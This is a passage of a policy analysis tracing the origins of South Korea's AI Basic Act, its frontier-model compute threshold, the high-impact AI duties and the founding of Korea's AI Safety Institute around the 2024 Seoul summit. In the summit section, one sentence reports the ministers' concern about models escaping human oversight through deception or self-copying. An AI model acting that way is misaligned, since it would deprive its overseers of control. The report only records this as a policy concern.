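The Assembly's science committee approved a merged text on 26 November, less than four weeks after the civil-society submission. By then there were 19 bills to merge, five from the ruling party, 12 from the opposition and two from both sides together, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024).

Jeong's bill looks like the main model for the Act. The Act kept the bill's title, on the development of AI and the creation of a foundation for trust, and added only the word "basic". The bill's duty on large models became Article 32, which keeps the requirements that operators manage risks throughout a system's life and monitor it for incidents. The overlap in the high-impact duties is weaker evidence, since many of the bills shared them.

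The committee changed the frontier clause. Jeong's version applied to generative AI, whereas Article 32 applies to AI above a certain size whatever its purpose, which is close to what the civil-society groups had requested. Article 32 also requires operators to submit the results of their safety measures to the ministry. Lee & Ko's summary of Jeong's bill includes no such duty, but Kim Woo-young's bill required similar reports. The texts do not show whether the committee took these ideas from the groups and Kim or from foreign rules with the same ideas.

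Few people seem to have noticed the clause. On the day of the committee vote, Yoo (2024) expected the law to exclude high-performance foundation models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The prediction appeared in *South Korea's basic law on AI moves closer to final approval*, a report for the regulatory news service MLex. The committee had not yet disclosed the details, so this could have been an error or a guess that the government would set the threshold very high. Either way, specialist journalists overlooked the clause, so it probably did not result from loud public demand.

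Other changes match requests in the submission. The groups had asked for a definition of AI compatible with the OECD's, and the Act defines an "AI system" in similar terms, according to Choi, as one that infers outputs such as predictions and decisions with varying autonomy. They had also complained that the bills left out education. In CSET's translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the final list of high-impact areas includes the assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary school. These matches are weak evidence of civil-society influence, because the EU's law also covers education and a drafter could have taken it from there.

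### Why "high-risk" became "high-impact"

None of the 11 bills in the October comparison used the term "high-impact". The merged text did, so the change came either from one of the eight later bills or from the committee. The law's supporters gave no clear public explanation for the change. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) used the new term when it announced the Act but did not comment on the choice.

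One possible reason is that "high-risk" sounded too accusatory for ordinary products such as medical devices. If the committee wanted to reassure companies, it had limited success. Park Seong-gyu (박성규) of My Daily reported on 3 December that the industry considered "high-impact AI" vague. Companies feared that the category would include AI already used in self-driving cars and medical equipment, and they regarded the duties to plan for risks and keep records as a considerable burden. The list was also no shorter under the new name, because pupil assessment had been added.

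A more ordinary explanation fits the drafting better. The old bills already defined high-risk areas as those where AI could have "a significant impact" on life, safety and rights, so the new name describes the definition more exactly. It also addressed an objection from the civil-society groups, who had pointed out that not every AI system in a high-risk area is itself high-risk. Under the Act, a system qualifies only if it is in a listed area and could have a serious effect. Both reasons may have played a part, but no document supports either, and the change of term should not count as evidence that companies diluted the law.

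### The votes

The science committee approved the bill unanimously on 26 November. Earlier on the day that President Yoon declared martial law, Park Seong-gyu reported that lawmakers planned to take the bill through the Legislation and Judiciary Committee on 9 December and the full Assembly on 10 December. Those votes took place on 17 and 26 December. The crisis cannot have triggered the law, because parliament had already scheduled the votes. At most, it delayed the law by about two weeks.

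The crisis did come up in the debate on 17 December, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. The bill exempted AI for defence and national security, and left the limits of the exemption to a decree. Kim Yong-min, an opposition member, asked whether the exemption could cover the kind of tracking used to follow lawmakers' movements during the "insurrection". He suggested treating defence AI as high-impact. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, replied that the bill was a basic law and that separate legislation could deal with defence.

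Park Jun-tae of the ruling party objected to Article 40, which allows MSIT to investigate suspected violations, because the original bills had contained nothing like it. If he was right, the committee had strengthened enforcement while merging the bills, which the champions explanation would not predict. A copyright official from the culture ministry wanted generative AI companies to disclose a list of their training data. Kim Hyun of the opposition called this unacceptable, and the science minister said the acting president had settled the matter that morning.

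The newspaper's account contains no argument about the safety institute or the frontier clause. Andrews gives a similar picture of the whole debate in the new Assembly, which Min recalls as mostly about which body would enforce the law and how far regulation should extend. At the final vote, 260 of the 264 lawmakers taking part voted in favour. A majority that large makes it hard to identify a single trigger, since lawmakers could support the bill for quite different reasons, such as wanting data centres or protection from biased hiring software, without caring about Article 32.

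### Domestic harm as a fifth explanation

Public alarm at home could also have prompted particular clauses, as later accounts imply. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the Lee Luda chatbot (also spelled iLuda or Iruda) and the 2024 deepfake scandal just before it introduces the law. A harm could have triggered a clause only if it came first, and the clause should address something similar.

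Lee Luda passes the first of these tests for the high-risk rules, because the scandal came nearly a year before the first bill with specific high-risk duties. But the chatbot fits the rules badly. It was entertainment, while the usual lists of high-risk uses cover power stations, hospitals and loan decisions. It might not have needed a label under the clauses on generative AI either, because the original version, as Park and colleagues explain, retrieved whole sentences from a database of real conversations instead of composing its own. The scandal can help explain why lawmakers became interested in duties on AI companies, but not why they chose these duties. It had also been over for more than three years when the Act passed.

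The deepfake scandal came too late to have prompted the first labelling clauses. The outcry came in August 2024, after Telegram users, many of them teenagers, had shared sexual deepfakes of people they knew. Ahn's and Jeong's bills had required labels on generative AI since June or, at the latest, 1 July. Politicians were already worried about deepfakes, and in December 2023 an amended election law banned election-related ones in the 90 days before a vote, according to Lee. This earlier worry could well have led to the labelling clauses. The summer scandal could have made them more popular, and may have influenced the final wording, which includes a specific duty to disclose that deepfake output comes from AI. A separate criminal law in September set a penalty of up to three years in prison for viewing sexual deepfakes.

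Fear of deepfakes may have delayed the AI law. According to Min, it was one reason the previous Assembly did not pass a bill built around "permit first, regulate later". If so, domestic harm also changed what kind of law South Korea could pass.

The National Human Rights Commission, a state body, had a more general concern with harm. According to the civil-society groups, it recommended compulsory human rights impact assessments and wanted the law to spell out people's rights and provide a procedure for redress. Its influence is easiest to trace in the assessments, although they did not become compulsory. Lee Hoon-ki's bill asked companies to make an effort to carry them out, and the Act does the same for high-impact AI, giving companies that comply an advantage in public procurement. The recommendations that the groups cite concern people affected by automated decisions and have no obvious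 connection to a computing threshold or a laboratory for testing models.

The groups' own examples of harm support the same conclusion. They mention KB Kookmin Bank, which dismissed 240 call-centre advisers at once after introducing an AI service in 2023, and an industrial robot that crushed a worker to death after mistaking him for a box. Both are cases of AI in a particular workplace. The case that existing harms prompted the institute is slightly stronger, since SPRi cited deepfakes and cyberattacks when explaining why governments were founding such bodies. But it also cited experts' fears of losing control of a superintelligent system, which had not happened in South Korea.

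Domestic harm was therefore one cause of the high-impact rules and the labels, but hardly a cause of Article 32. The people who made the Telegram images did not need a model anywhere near the frontier, and Lee Luda was a small system even by 2020 standards, so a lawmaker trying to prevent either from happening again would have had no reason to measure computing power.

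## What the AI Basic Act requires for high-impact and frontier AI

In December 2024 the National Assembly decided which kinds of AI would carry duties, but it left most of the numbers and procedures to the government. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a law firm's review of drafts from September 2025, describes four layers: the Act, the enforcement decree, ministerial notices on how to comply, and non-binding guidelines. Only the Act dates from 2024, since MSIT wrote the other layers in 2025 and 2026.

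### Which systems count as high-impact

Article 2 names ten areas in which AI can be high-impact. In CSET's translation, these range from energy and drinking water to hiring, loans and decisions by public bodies. They are essentially the areas that most of the 2024 bills listed, plus the assessment of pupils. The government can add areas by decree, but its draft of November 2025 added none, according to a news report (Lee 2025, *S. Korea*). Civil society groups called the planned regulation "virtually non-existent", while companies argued that it would make Korean AI less competitive.

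Officials also interpret the definition of high-impact AI narrowly. Jie reported that when the Act took effect in January 2026, they applied the definition only to systems that make decisions without human intervention. They knew of no Korean service that qualified, though fully self-driving vehicles might in future. CSET's translation of Article 2 does not require that a system operate without human intervention. A bank that scores loan applicants with AI is in a listed area, and a refusal can seriously affect the applicant, so the bank's model could well be high-impact under the Act's wording. The officials' interpretation would exclude the model if an employee makes the final decision.

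Article 33 requires companies to check whether their AI is high-impact before they offer it. If they are unsure, they can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT). The ministry considers the area of use, the extent, severity and frequency of the risks to fundamental rights, and the features of the sector, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* (2025). It normally has 30 days to answer and can extend that once by another 30, according to MSIT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An expert committee may advise the ministry, and a company that disagrees can go to court.

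Despite the procedure, companies were still confused about the criteria eight months after the Act took effect, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026).

### What operators of high-impact AI must do

Article 34 gives operators the duties that Jeong's bill had proposed: risk management, explanation of results, user protection, human oversight and documentation. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, an explanation has to include the main criteria behind a result and an overview of the training data.

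If a bank's scoring model did qualify, the draft decree would require the bank to post the main points of its risk, explanation and user protection plans on its website, with the name and contact details of the person who supervises the system. The bank could leave out trade secrets, and it would have to keep the records for five years. Under the draft notice on operators' duties, as Baker Botts describes it, operators should also test unusual cases, watch for unsafe behaviour while the system runs, and decide in advance when a person can interrupt it.

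Two exemptions in the draft decree reduce the work. The bank doesn't have to repeat a duty that the model's developer has already carried out, unless the bank substantially changes how the model functions. If a company has taken similar measures under another law, such as the one on digital medical products, MSIT treats that company's duties under the Act as fulfilled.

The draft decree lists seven items for the voluntary impact assessment in Article 35, including the groups affected, the rights at stake and a plan for improvements. One of the ministry's examples is a recruitment system that discriminates between job applicants by sex.

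### The frontier clause

Article 32 requires operators to manage a model's risks over its life cycle, respond to safety incidents and report the results to MSIT. The threshold of 10^26 operations is not enough by itself to bring a model under the clause. In the draft decree of September 2025, a system had to reach the threshold "and" meet criteria that the minister would publish, taking into account technical progress and the degree of risk. When the Act took effect, Digital Today listed three conditions that a system must meet together:

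1. Its developer used at least 10^26 operations in total to train it.
2. It uses the most advanced AI technology.
3. It could have a broad and serious effect on people's fundamental rights.

BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) gives nearly the same list but adds life and physical safety to the third condition. BSA is a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI.

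Some summaries differ. Cooley, a law firm, treats the computing threshold as sufficient. Baker Botts wrote that the clause would cover systems above the threshold "or otherwise designated" as frontier or high-risk, which is broader than the threshold alone. But Baker Botts was describing the same September draft in which Chambers found an "and", and the two later lists support Chambers. BSA itself omits the other two conditions in one passage, so this seems an easy mistake to make.

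The extra conditions matter more as computing gets cheaper. A threshold alone would cover more and more ordinary models, but with all three conditions, the clause stops covering a model once it no longer uses the most advanced technology. The third condition also partly answers ITIF, which argues that computing power predicts risk poorly and wants the Assembly to remove it from Article 32. The disadvantage is that developers can't easily tell in advance whether MSIT will consider a risk broad and serious, though they can count operations.

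In August 2026, seven months after the Act took effect, MSIT was still consulting on the notice that specifies how to comply with Article 32. The draft applies to developers and to any company whose "substantial modification" brings a model under the article. BSA objects that a company adapting someone else's model would have to document risks from the original training without access to the training data or test results. The objection seems fair, but the problem should be rare. Adapting a model usually takes far less computing than training it, so an adaptation would normally push a model over the threshold only if the original was already just below it.

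The draft notice is stricter about incidents. An operator would have to report a safety incident to MSIT within 24 hours of learning of it, describe its initial response within a further seven days, and submit a final report on a 15-day deadline. The September 2025 draft had allowed seven days for reports of serious incidents. BSA compares the new deadlines with two foreign laws:

| Rules | Normal deadline for the first report | Shorter deadlines |
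|---|---|---|
| South Korea, draft notice for Article 32 | 24 hours | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days | 10 days after a possible death; 2 days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California, frontier models | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The European row covers high-risk uses rather than frontier models, so California is the better comparison. MSIT has proposed a much shorter deadline than California's for most incidents, against the wishes of a large industry association. This is some evidence that the ministry doesn't simply write what companies want, though only about its conduct in 2026.

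### How much computing the threshold represents

An operation here is a single calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A common rule for estimating the total used in training is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it is trained on, often parts of words. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those count.

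For a model with 30 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the calculation is:

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^24 operations

That is 1.8% of the threshold. To reach 10^26, the developer would need about 1.7 trillion active parameters with the same data, or about 556 trillion tokens with the same number of parameters.

The next table repeats the calculation for larger hypothetical models and compares them with the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, which is 10^25, a tenth of the Korean one.

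| Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Share of Korean threshold | Above the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.8% | No |
| 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 12% | Yes |
| 300 billion | 30 trillion | 5.4 × 10^25 | 54% | Yes |
| 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 120% | Yes |

A Korean company could therefore train a model more than three times as large as the first one, on twice as much data, and still be far below the Korean threshold. The model would exceed the European threshold, which would apply if the company sold it in Europe.

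The rule gives only a rough figure. MSIT's draft notice also counts computing used for data preparation and later fine-tuning, unless it contributed little to the model's capabilities. The draft guidelines accept theoretical estimates, statistical estimates and hardware logs as measurements.

When Article 32, the frontier clause, took effect in January 2026, the government believed that no model in South Korea or abroad met its criteria, Jie reported. A developer could still have used 10^26 operations, enough to pass the computing test, if its model failed one of the other two tests. Models released since then may meet all three.

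### The institute, investigations and fines

According to the Stimson Center, Article 12, the legal basis for Korea AISI, calls on the science minister to establish, designate or operate a safety institute that studies AI risks and cooperates with others on them. Cooley also lists developing standards among the institute's tasks. ITIF wants the institute to have a wider role.

Under Article 40, MSIT can inspect a company's premises and demand data if it suspects a breach of the rules on transparency, high-impact AI or frontier safety. It can then order the company to stop and correct the breach. According to Cooley, the ministry can use such an order to suspend a service that threatens safety.

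The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000. Jie reported that companies would face fines only for ignoring a corrective order, but Chambers lists two breaches that can lead to a fine directly.

| Breach | First legal consequence |
|---|---|
| No advance notice that a product uses high-impact or generative AI | Fine |
| Large foreign company has no representative in South Korea | Fine |
| Neglect of the duties for high-impact AI | Corrective order; fine if the company ignores it |
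| Neglect of the frontier clause | Corrective order; fine if the company ignores it |
| No impact assessment | None, but the company loses its priority in public procurement |

A company can therefore be fined immediately for a missing notice but not for failing to assess the risks of a frontier model. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) confirms that breaches of the high-impact duties bring no immediate fine. MSIT has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

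The Act's maximum fine of 30 million won is negligible for a large developer. It is 0.003% of 1 trillion won in annual revenue, which is one of the criteria for having to appoint a Korean representative. An order to suspend a service could cost a company much more, though the Act's fine for defying that order is also at most 30 million won.

### How much of the Act is promotion

The Act as passed had 43 articles. By a rough count based on the official English headings (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2025), 15 of them, or 35%, concern developing AI technology and supporting the industry. These are Articles 13 to 26, which form the chapter on that subject, and Article 37, which covers funding for it. Six articles (31 to 36), or 14%, contain the rules for companies on transparency, frontier safety, high-impact AI and foreign companies' representatives. Most of the others deal with definitions,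 planning, government bodies, ethics and administration.

The Act has more than twice as many articles that promote the industry as articles that regulate companies. This count is crude because it gives a paragraph on start-ups the same weight as the frontier clause. Some articles are also hard to classify. Article 13 supports both the development and the safe use of AI, and Article 30 offers companies help with safety certification.

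The amended Act moved further towards promotion. It has three new articles, one to help users pay for AI products and services and two on research institutes (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). Promotion now accounts for 18 of 46 articles, or 39%, while six articles still set rules for companies. The government's next draft of changes to the decree, from May 2026, also mainly concerned support. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes plans to give certain AI products priority in public procurement and to count jobseekers and farmers among the groups with poor access to AI.

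### The "world first" claim

MSIT had already published evidence against its officials' claim that South Korea was the first in the world to impose legal safety obligations on frontier AI. Its November 2025 announcement of the draft decree justified the 10^26 threshold by citing the EU's threshold of 10^25 and the 10^26 threshold in California's frontier AI law, SB 53.

The dates do not support the claim either. The EU passed its AI Act before South Korea passed its own, and the European duties for the largest general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, before the Korean law took effect. South Korea's Assembly passed its law in December 2024, and California's SB 53 became law the following September. But SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks before the Korean law.

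The EU and South Korea both have rules based on AI's application and rules based on technical thresholds. Jie's explanation of the difference, that the EU regulates by application and South Korea by technical thresholds, therefore covers only part of European law. Korea AISI has published a Korean guide to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office had begun to use its enforcement powers by September 2026.

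Digital Today made the narrower, more defensible claim that the Act was the first basic law in the world to take effect that covers both the promotion and the regulation of AI. That does not establish who regulated frontier models first. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible, told reporters that the government was not boasting about being first and was working from "the most basic level of global consensus".

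Korean lawmakers had a foreign statute to learn from for Article 32. By the time they merged their bills in November 2024, the EU had already combined duties for high-risk uses with separate duties for models above a computing threshold.

### Whom the Act binds, and how hard

The rules in force have the narrow duties, high thresholds and generous exemptions that the champions explanation predicted. In January 2026 the government saw no model that fell under the frontier clause and no domestic service that fell under the high-impact rules. This supports the explanation less strongly than it seems to, because the government, not the legislature, made the choices that narrowed the rules' coverage. In 2025 MSIT set the threshold at 10^26, though it could have chosen 10^25, and added the other two conditions. The government also interpreted the law to mean that high-impact AI must be fully automated.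 When lawmakers voted for Article 32, they did not know which companies it would cover.

In 2024, the Assembly itself set the low maximum fine, required a corrective order before a fine for most duties, and made the impact assessment voluntary. It also let a ministry that promotes the industry set the threshold, although civil society groups had asked for an independent regulator. These choices suggest that lawmakers were unwilling to burden companies much for the sake of safety, and make it unlikely that the Assembly passed Article 32 because it expected a frontier model to cause a disaster soon.

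They do much less to distinguish the four explanations. Large Korean companies would prefer light duties. But a government that wanted a safety law to show its summit partners, or to match European practice on paper, would also have had little reason to make compliance expensive. Under the ambition explanation, lawmakers would have tried not to burden models that the state hoped to fund.

The Act also applies to foreign companies whose AI affects users in South Korea, but its penalties make it implausible that the purpose was to hinder foreign competitors. A high threshold would serve that purpose if foreign developers reached it first, but a $21,000 penalty would hardly deter a company that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, and a suspension order would also affect the Korean businesses that use the company's services.

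## The summit record and the founding of the safety institute

The government could found the institute without the Assembly, so most of the evidence about its origin is in announcements by ministers and officials between November 2023 and November 2024. Some of those announcements are also relevant to the Act.

### How South Korea became co-host

As the first AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park in England on 1 November 2023, the British technology minister, Michelle Donelan, told delegates that South Korea would host the next summit in six months and France the one after that (The Korea Times, *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits*, 2023). The Korean event was to be a "mini" summit, held mostly online, to review progress and prepare the agenda for France.

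It is unclear from the announcement whether Britain approached South Korea or South Korea volunteered. This complicates the hosting explanation, because a government that volunteers to host a safety summit may already want a safety policy, and hosting would then be partly a result of that wish.

President Yoon had been looking for such a role. He proposed new international norms for digital technology in New York in September 2022 and again in Paris in June 2023, and his government issued a Digital Bill of Rights in September 2023, according to Daum's *Korea, Britain to co-host global AI safety summit this week*. Safety was one of the bill's five principles, alongside freedom, fairness, innovation and solidarity. Just before Bletchley, his office expected him to call for global rules on AI and a new international organisation, according to The Korea Times' *Yoon to attend global AI Safety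 Summit by videoconference* (2023). In his speech, he warned that disinformation could threaten elections and that the digital gap was widening the economic gap, Daum's *Yoon warns that disinformation can threaten freedom at AI Safety Summit* reported. The reports of his speech contain no proposal for a Korean body to test AI models.

His science minister, Lee Jong-ho, did not arrive with one either. Lee wanted an AI organisation under the United Nations, and he wanted safety "within the scope that does not hinder the development of AI technology", according to The Korea Times' *Korea calls for AI reliability at global summit* (2023). According to MSIT's own account of the trip, published as South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023), the delegation also promoted low-power AI chips, asked for support for Busan's bid to host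 the 2030 World Expo, and told other governments that South Korea favoured minimal regulation. MSIT presented the co-host role as proof that the country was a global power in AI. At this stage, hosting looks more like a success for Korean diplomacy than a commitment to a new domestic policy.

### The first mention of an institute

An official plan for a safety institute from before 1 November 2023 would seriously weaken the hosting explanation, but the earliest documented reference to one is from 7 November. According to Asia Economy's *Korea Leads Global AI Norm Discussions... Hosts AI Safety Summit*, Lee told reporters that day that his ministry would conduct "in-depth reviews" of ideas raised at Bletchley, including a framework for safety tests and a safety research institute. The ministry's written statement the next day called these "new topics" that had emerged from the summit.

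Lee presented the idea of an institute as something he had brought back from abroad. Ministries like to appear ahead of events, so if his staff had already been working on an institute, he would have had good reason to mention it. His statement therefore deserves more weight than most official accounts of a policy's origin, although a confidential plan could be older. The statement also corrects Maeil Business Newspaper, which later dated the idea to the Seoul summit of May 2024.

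At the same summit where South Korea became the next host, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, presented their plans for national safety institutes. South Korea might have wanted an institute because it was about to host, or because Britain and the United States were each getting one. The November date fits both explanations equally well. The events of the next six months are more informative, because a host had a deadline in May, while a government copying its allies could have gone ahead at any time.

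### The April plan

The government's main AI plan, the *AI-Semiconductor Initiative* (2024), still did not include the institute four weeks before the Seoul summit. Yoon had unveiled the outline on 9 April, and the ministries dated the full text 25 April. The plan aimed to make South Korea one of the world's top three countries in AI and the leader in low-power AI chips. "AI safety" was the third of its nine technology tasks and covered research into explaining what AI models do, detecting deepfakes, defending models against attack and keeping more autonomous AI under human control. The work was to start in 2025 and produce its main results by 2027.

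The same plan announced many new organisations, including a presidential AI committee, an AI research hub with foreign scientists, regional AI centres and a chip innovation centre in the United States. It had a separate entry for the Seoul summit. The plan did not include a safety institute in either place, though one would have fitted easily.

The institute may be absent because the government had not yet decided to found it, or because it was saving the news for the summit. A presidential official's remarks on 21 May, the day of Yoon's pledge, make the first explanation more likely. The official told reporters that the government was still discussing where and how to set up the institute and how to pay for it, according to Asia Economy's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*. A day later, Lee named ETRI as the location. The official may have been leaving that detail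 to the minister, but even then the summit determined when the public heard of it.

The same official traced the institute back to the April plan because safety was one of the plan's nine tasks. The plan does show that the government already wanted to fund safety research as part of its attempt to catch up with the leading AI countries, which supports the ambition explanation. But it does not show that anyone wanted a separate institute, since MSIT could have given all of that research to existing laboratories.

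The April plan also gives some evidence about the unpublished later drafts of the consolidated bill, which was then still before the old Assembly. The ministries' one-line summary of the bill lists advance notice and trust measures for high-risk AI and watermarks for generative AI, but no computing threshold or safety institute. The summary ends with "etc.", so the drafts may have included either. However, the plan advertised the coming safety summit on the same page, so the ministries would probably have mentioned a new duty on the largest models if the bill had contained one.

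The ministries presented both the AI bill and the summit as part of South Korea's leadership in AI norms. They argued that passing the law quickly would help the country lead the international debate and make investment more predictable for companies. The law would have been most useful to South Korea as host if it had passed before the summit, but the Assembly let the bill lapse a week after the event. Hosting may have added to the support for a law, but it was not enough to get one passed in time.

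### What the summit produced

The summit took place on 21 and 22 May 2024. Yoon and Sunak chaired an online session for leaders on the first day, and ministers met in Seoul on the second. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) reproduces the three government texts. Companies made separate promises, and *Global AI Safety Institutes* (Yoo, Noh and colleagues, 2024), a briefing from the state software policy institute SPRi, describes one of them.

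| Text | Who agreed to it | Main content on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May | 10 countries and the EU | Support for creating or expanding safety institutes, research programmes "and/or" similar bodies |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, annexed to the Declaration | The same | Cooperation on safety science; an ambition to build an international network |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May | 27 countries and the EU | Frameworks for managing the risks of frontier AI; work on thresholds for severe risk |
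| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May | 16 companies | Risk assessment, published thresholds, no release if risks remain too high |
| Seoul AI Business Pledge, May | 14 Korean and foreign companies | Use of feedback from safety institutes, alongside continued investment in advanced AI and help for start-ups |

None of these texts was legally binding, and the Declaration did not require South Korea to found an institute. Its "and/or" wording meant that a research programme was enough, and South Korea had announced one in April. The pledge of a new institute therefore went further than the text Yoon was asking other leaders to accept. As host, he may have wanted something of his own to announce, but his government may also have wanted to avoid being left out of a network of institutes.

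The Ministerial Statement was the most specific about danger. It described severe risks from models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or that could escape human oversight through deception or by copying themselves. Ministers recognised their role in setting up frameworks for such models and promoting outside evaluations of them. They also planned to develop proposals for risk thresholds before the next summit, in France.

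Naver and Samsung Electronics were the only Korean companies among the 16 original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's list also included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Zhipu AI from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that the signatories promised to assess risks at every stage of a model's life, to define which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. LG, SK Telecom and Kakao were not on the original list, which grew later.

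These promises could have indirectly helped get the frontier clause into the Act. Once Naver and Samsung had publicly accepted that frontier developers should assess and reduce risks, they would have found it harder to oppose a law requiring much the same. Whether they had wanted to oppose such a law depends on what they asked for at home.

### From safety to innovation and inclusion

The Bletchley summit had focused on the dangers of advanced AI, but the Korean and British hosts widened the agenda for Seoul. Their joint announcement in April subtitled the leaders' session "towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future", according to the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*. Wang Yun-jong, a deputy national security director under Yoon, told reporters that participants would discuss AI's benefits and risks "in a balanced manner", The Korea Times (2024)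 reported. The Declaration then described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals".

The change was partly a response to other governments. According to MSIT, several had asked South Korea at Bletchley to look for additional topics. But parts of the Ministerial Statement, a text on AI governance endorsed by ministers from 27 countries, clearly match Korean industrial policy. It encourages companies to use "low-power AI chips", a Korean export priority. Lee had promoted these chips at Bletchley, and the April plan aimed to make South Korea first in the world in the technology. The statement also promises easier access to AI resources for small companies and start-ups, and support for AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance.

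On the second day, the Korean foreign ministry ran a parallel conference, the AI Global Forum. Its *Opening Remarks* presented the forum as a continuation of Yoon's 2023 Paris proposal and warned that differing national regulations make compliance harder for industry. The presidential office considered the widening to be the summit's main achievement and saw South Korea's hosting of the summit as a sign of the country's determination to lead.

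In *The AI Seoul Summit*, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, see some merit in the complaint that the summit's extra topics diluted what had made the Bletchley summit distinctive. They still count the spread of safety institutes among the Seoul summit's real results.

South Korea influenced the summit at least as much as the summit influenced South Korea, as the widened agenda shows. It is therefore hard to believe that hosting the summit converted an industry-minded government to a new view of AI. Hosting may still help explain the safety institute, because a government can remain devoted to its industry and still want an institute to show its guests.

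### The summit texts and the frontier clause

If hosting the summit led to the frontier clause, some of the summit's language should appear in the law. The law does contain the general idea. The Ministerial Statement calls for frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models, the companies promised to assess risks over a model's whole life, and the Statement of Intent suggests monitoring safety incidents. Jeong Jeom-sik's bill, which was before lawmakers within six weeks, included all three kinds of duties.

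The match is weaker than it looks because requirements to manage risks over a system's life cycle were common in AI policy by then. A drafter could have found similar wording in the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, which the Seoul Declaration endorses.

The computing threshold that distinguishes Jeong's clause did not come from the summit. The Ministerial Statement lists criteria that governments might use to judge a frontier model, including its capabilities, its safeguards, its likely uses and misuses, and how many people it reaches. Computing power is not on the list, and none of the three government texts mentions it as a measure of risk. Article 32 also omits the outside evaluations and the attention to chemical and biological weapons that the ministers asked for. The summit may have made the subject respectable in the new Assembly, but a lawmaker working directly from its texts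 would probably have written a different clause.

### From the pledge to the opening

Yoon told the other leaders that South Korea would found an institute "to join the global network for strengthening AI safety". The official who explained the pledge afterwards expected a national research institution that would work with the safety teams that SK, Samsung, Naver and several universities had already set up.

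In late June, ETRI's president, Bang Seung-chan, mentioned Ha Jung-woo, head of Naver Cloud's AI innovation centre, as a possible director, according to Asia Economy's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*. To hire someone like that, a state laboratory would have to match corporate executives' pay. The government had just made this possible by letting research institutes spend technology royalties on salaries, and ETRI had earned 101.2 billion won in royalties over three years. The institute was to be in Pangyo, away from ETRI's headquarters in Daejeon.

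By October MSIT had a full plan for the institute. Its officials had visited Britain, the United States and Japan to study their safety institutes, and a preparatory committee had defined the Korean institute's functions. The institute would have three sections, for policy, evaluation and technology. It would start with 10 people from ETRI and some staff on loan from elsewhere, and add about 20 more starting in 2025, Asia Economy reported.

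The government eventually chose an academic, Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University who specializes in AI ethics. He became director on 12 November for a three-year term, according to Asia Economy's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director*. The candidate from Naver might have turned the job down, so the choice is only slight evidence against the view that the large companies were in charge.

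The Seoul summit explains the date of the pledge fairly well, but the government may have hurried to keep it because it wanted a director and an institute in place for the first meeting of the international network of safety institutes, in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November. The October plan assumed that the institute would be open in time to attend. The government appointed Kim eight days before the meeting and he attended it, but the opening ceremony in Pangyo did not take place until 27 November.

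### What the design reveals

Korea AISI opened with eight staff, all on loan from ETRI. Kim expected to have 18 people by January 2025 and about 30 eventually, whereas the British institute already had about 130 and paid some of them as much as 200 million won a year, according to Asia Economy. The newspaper attributed the staff shortage partly to placing Korea AISI under ETRI.

The official launch release, *AI Safety Institute launched as Korea's AI Research Hub* (2024), mentions preparations for the budget but gives no amount. Canada's 2024 budget plan, by contrast, included 50 million Canadian dollars for its institute before the institute existed, as Yoo and colleagues note. South Korea made its pledge in May, relied on borrowed staff in November and added new posts the following year, which is consistent with an unbudgeted decision. If the government had planned the institute since 2023,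 it would probably have had money and posts ready.

Speed is also the simplest reason for choosing ETRI. The laboratory already had researchers, a payroll and a legal identity, so MSIT could open an institute there within six months without a new law. But the United States had already put its institute inside a standards agency, and Japan had put its own inside a state IT agency. The Korean institute's three sections also cover the work that Yoo and colleagues found in the foreign institutes. Together with the study visits, these similarities are good evidence that South Korea copied the form of its institute from abroad.

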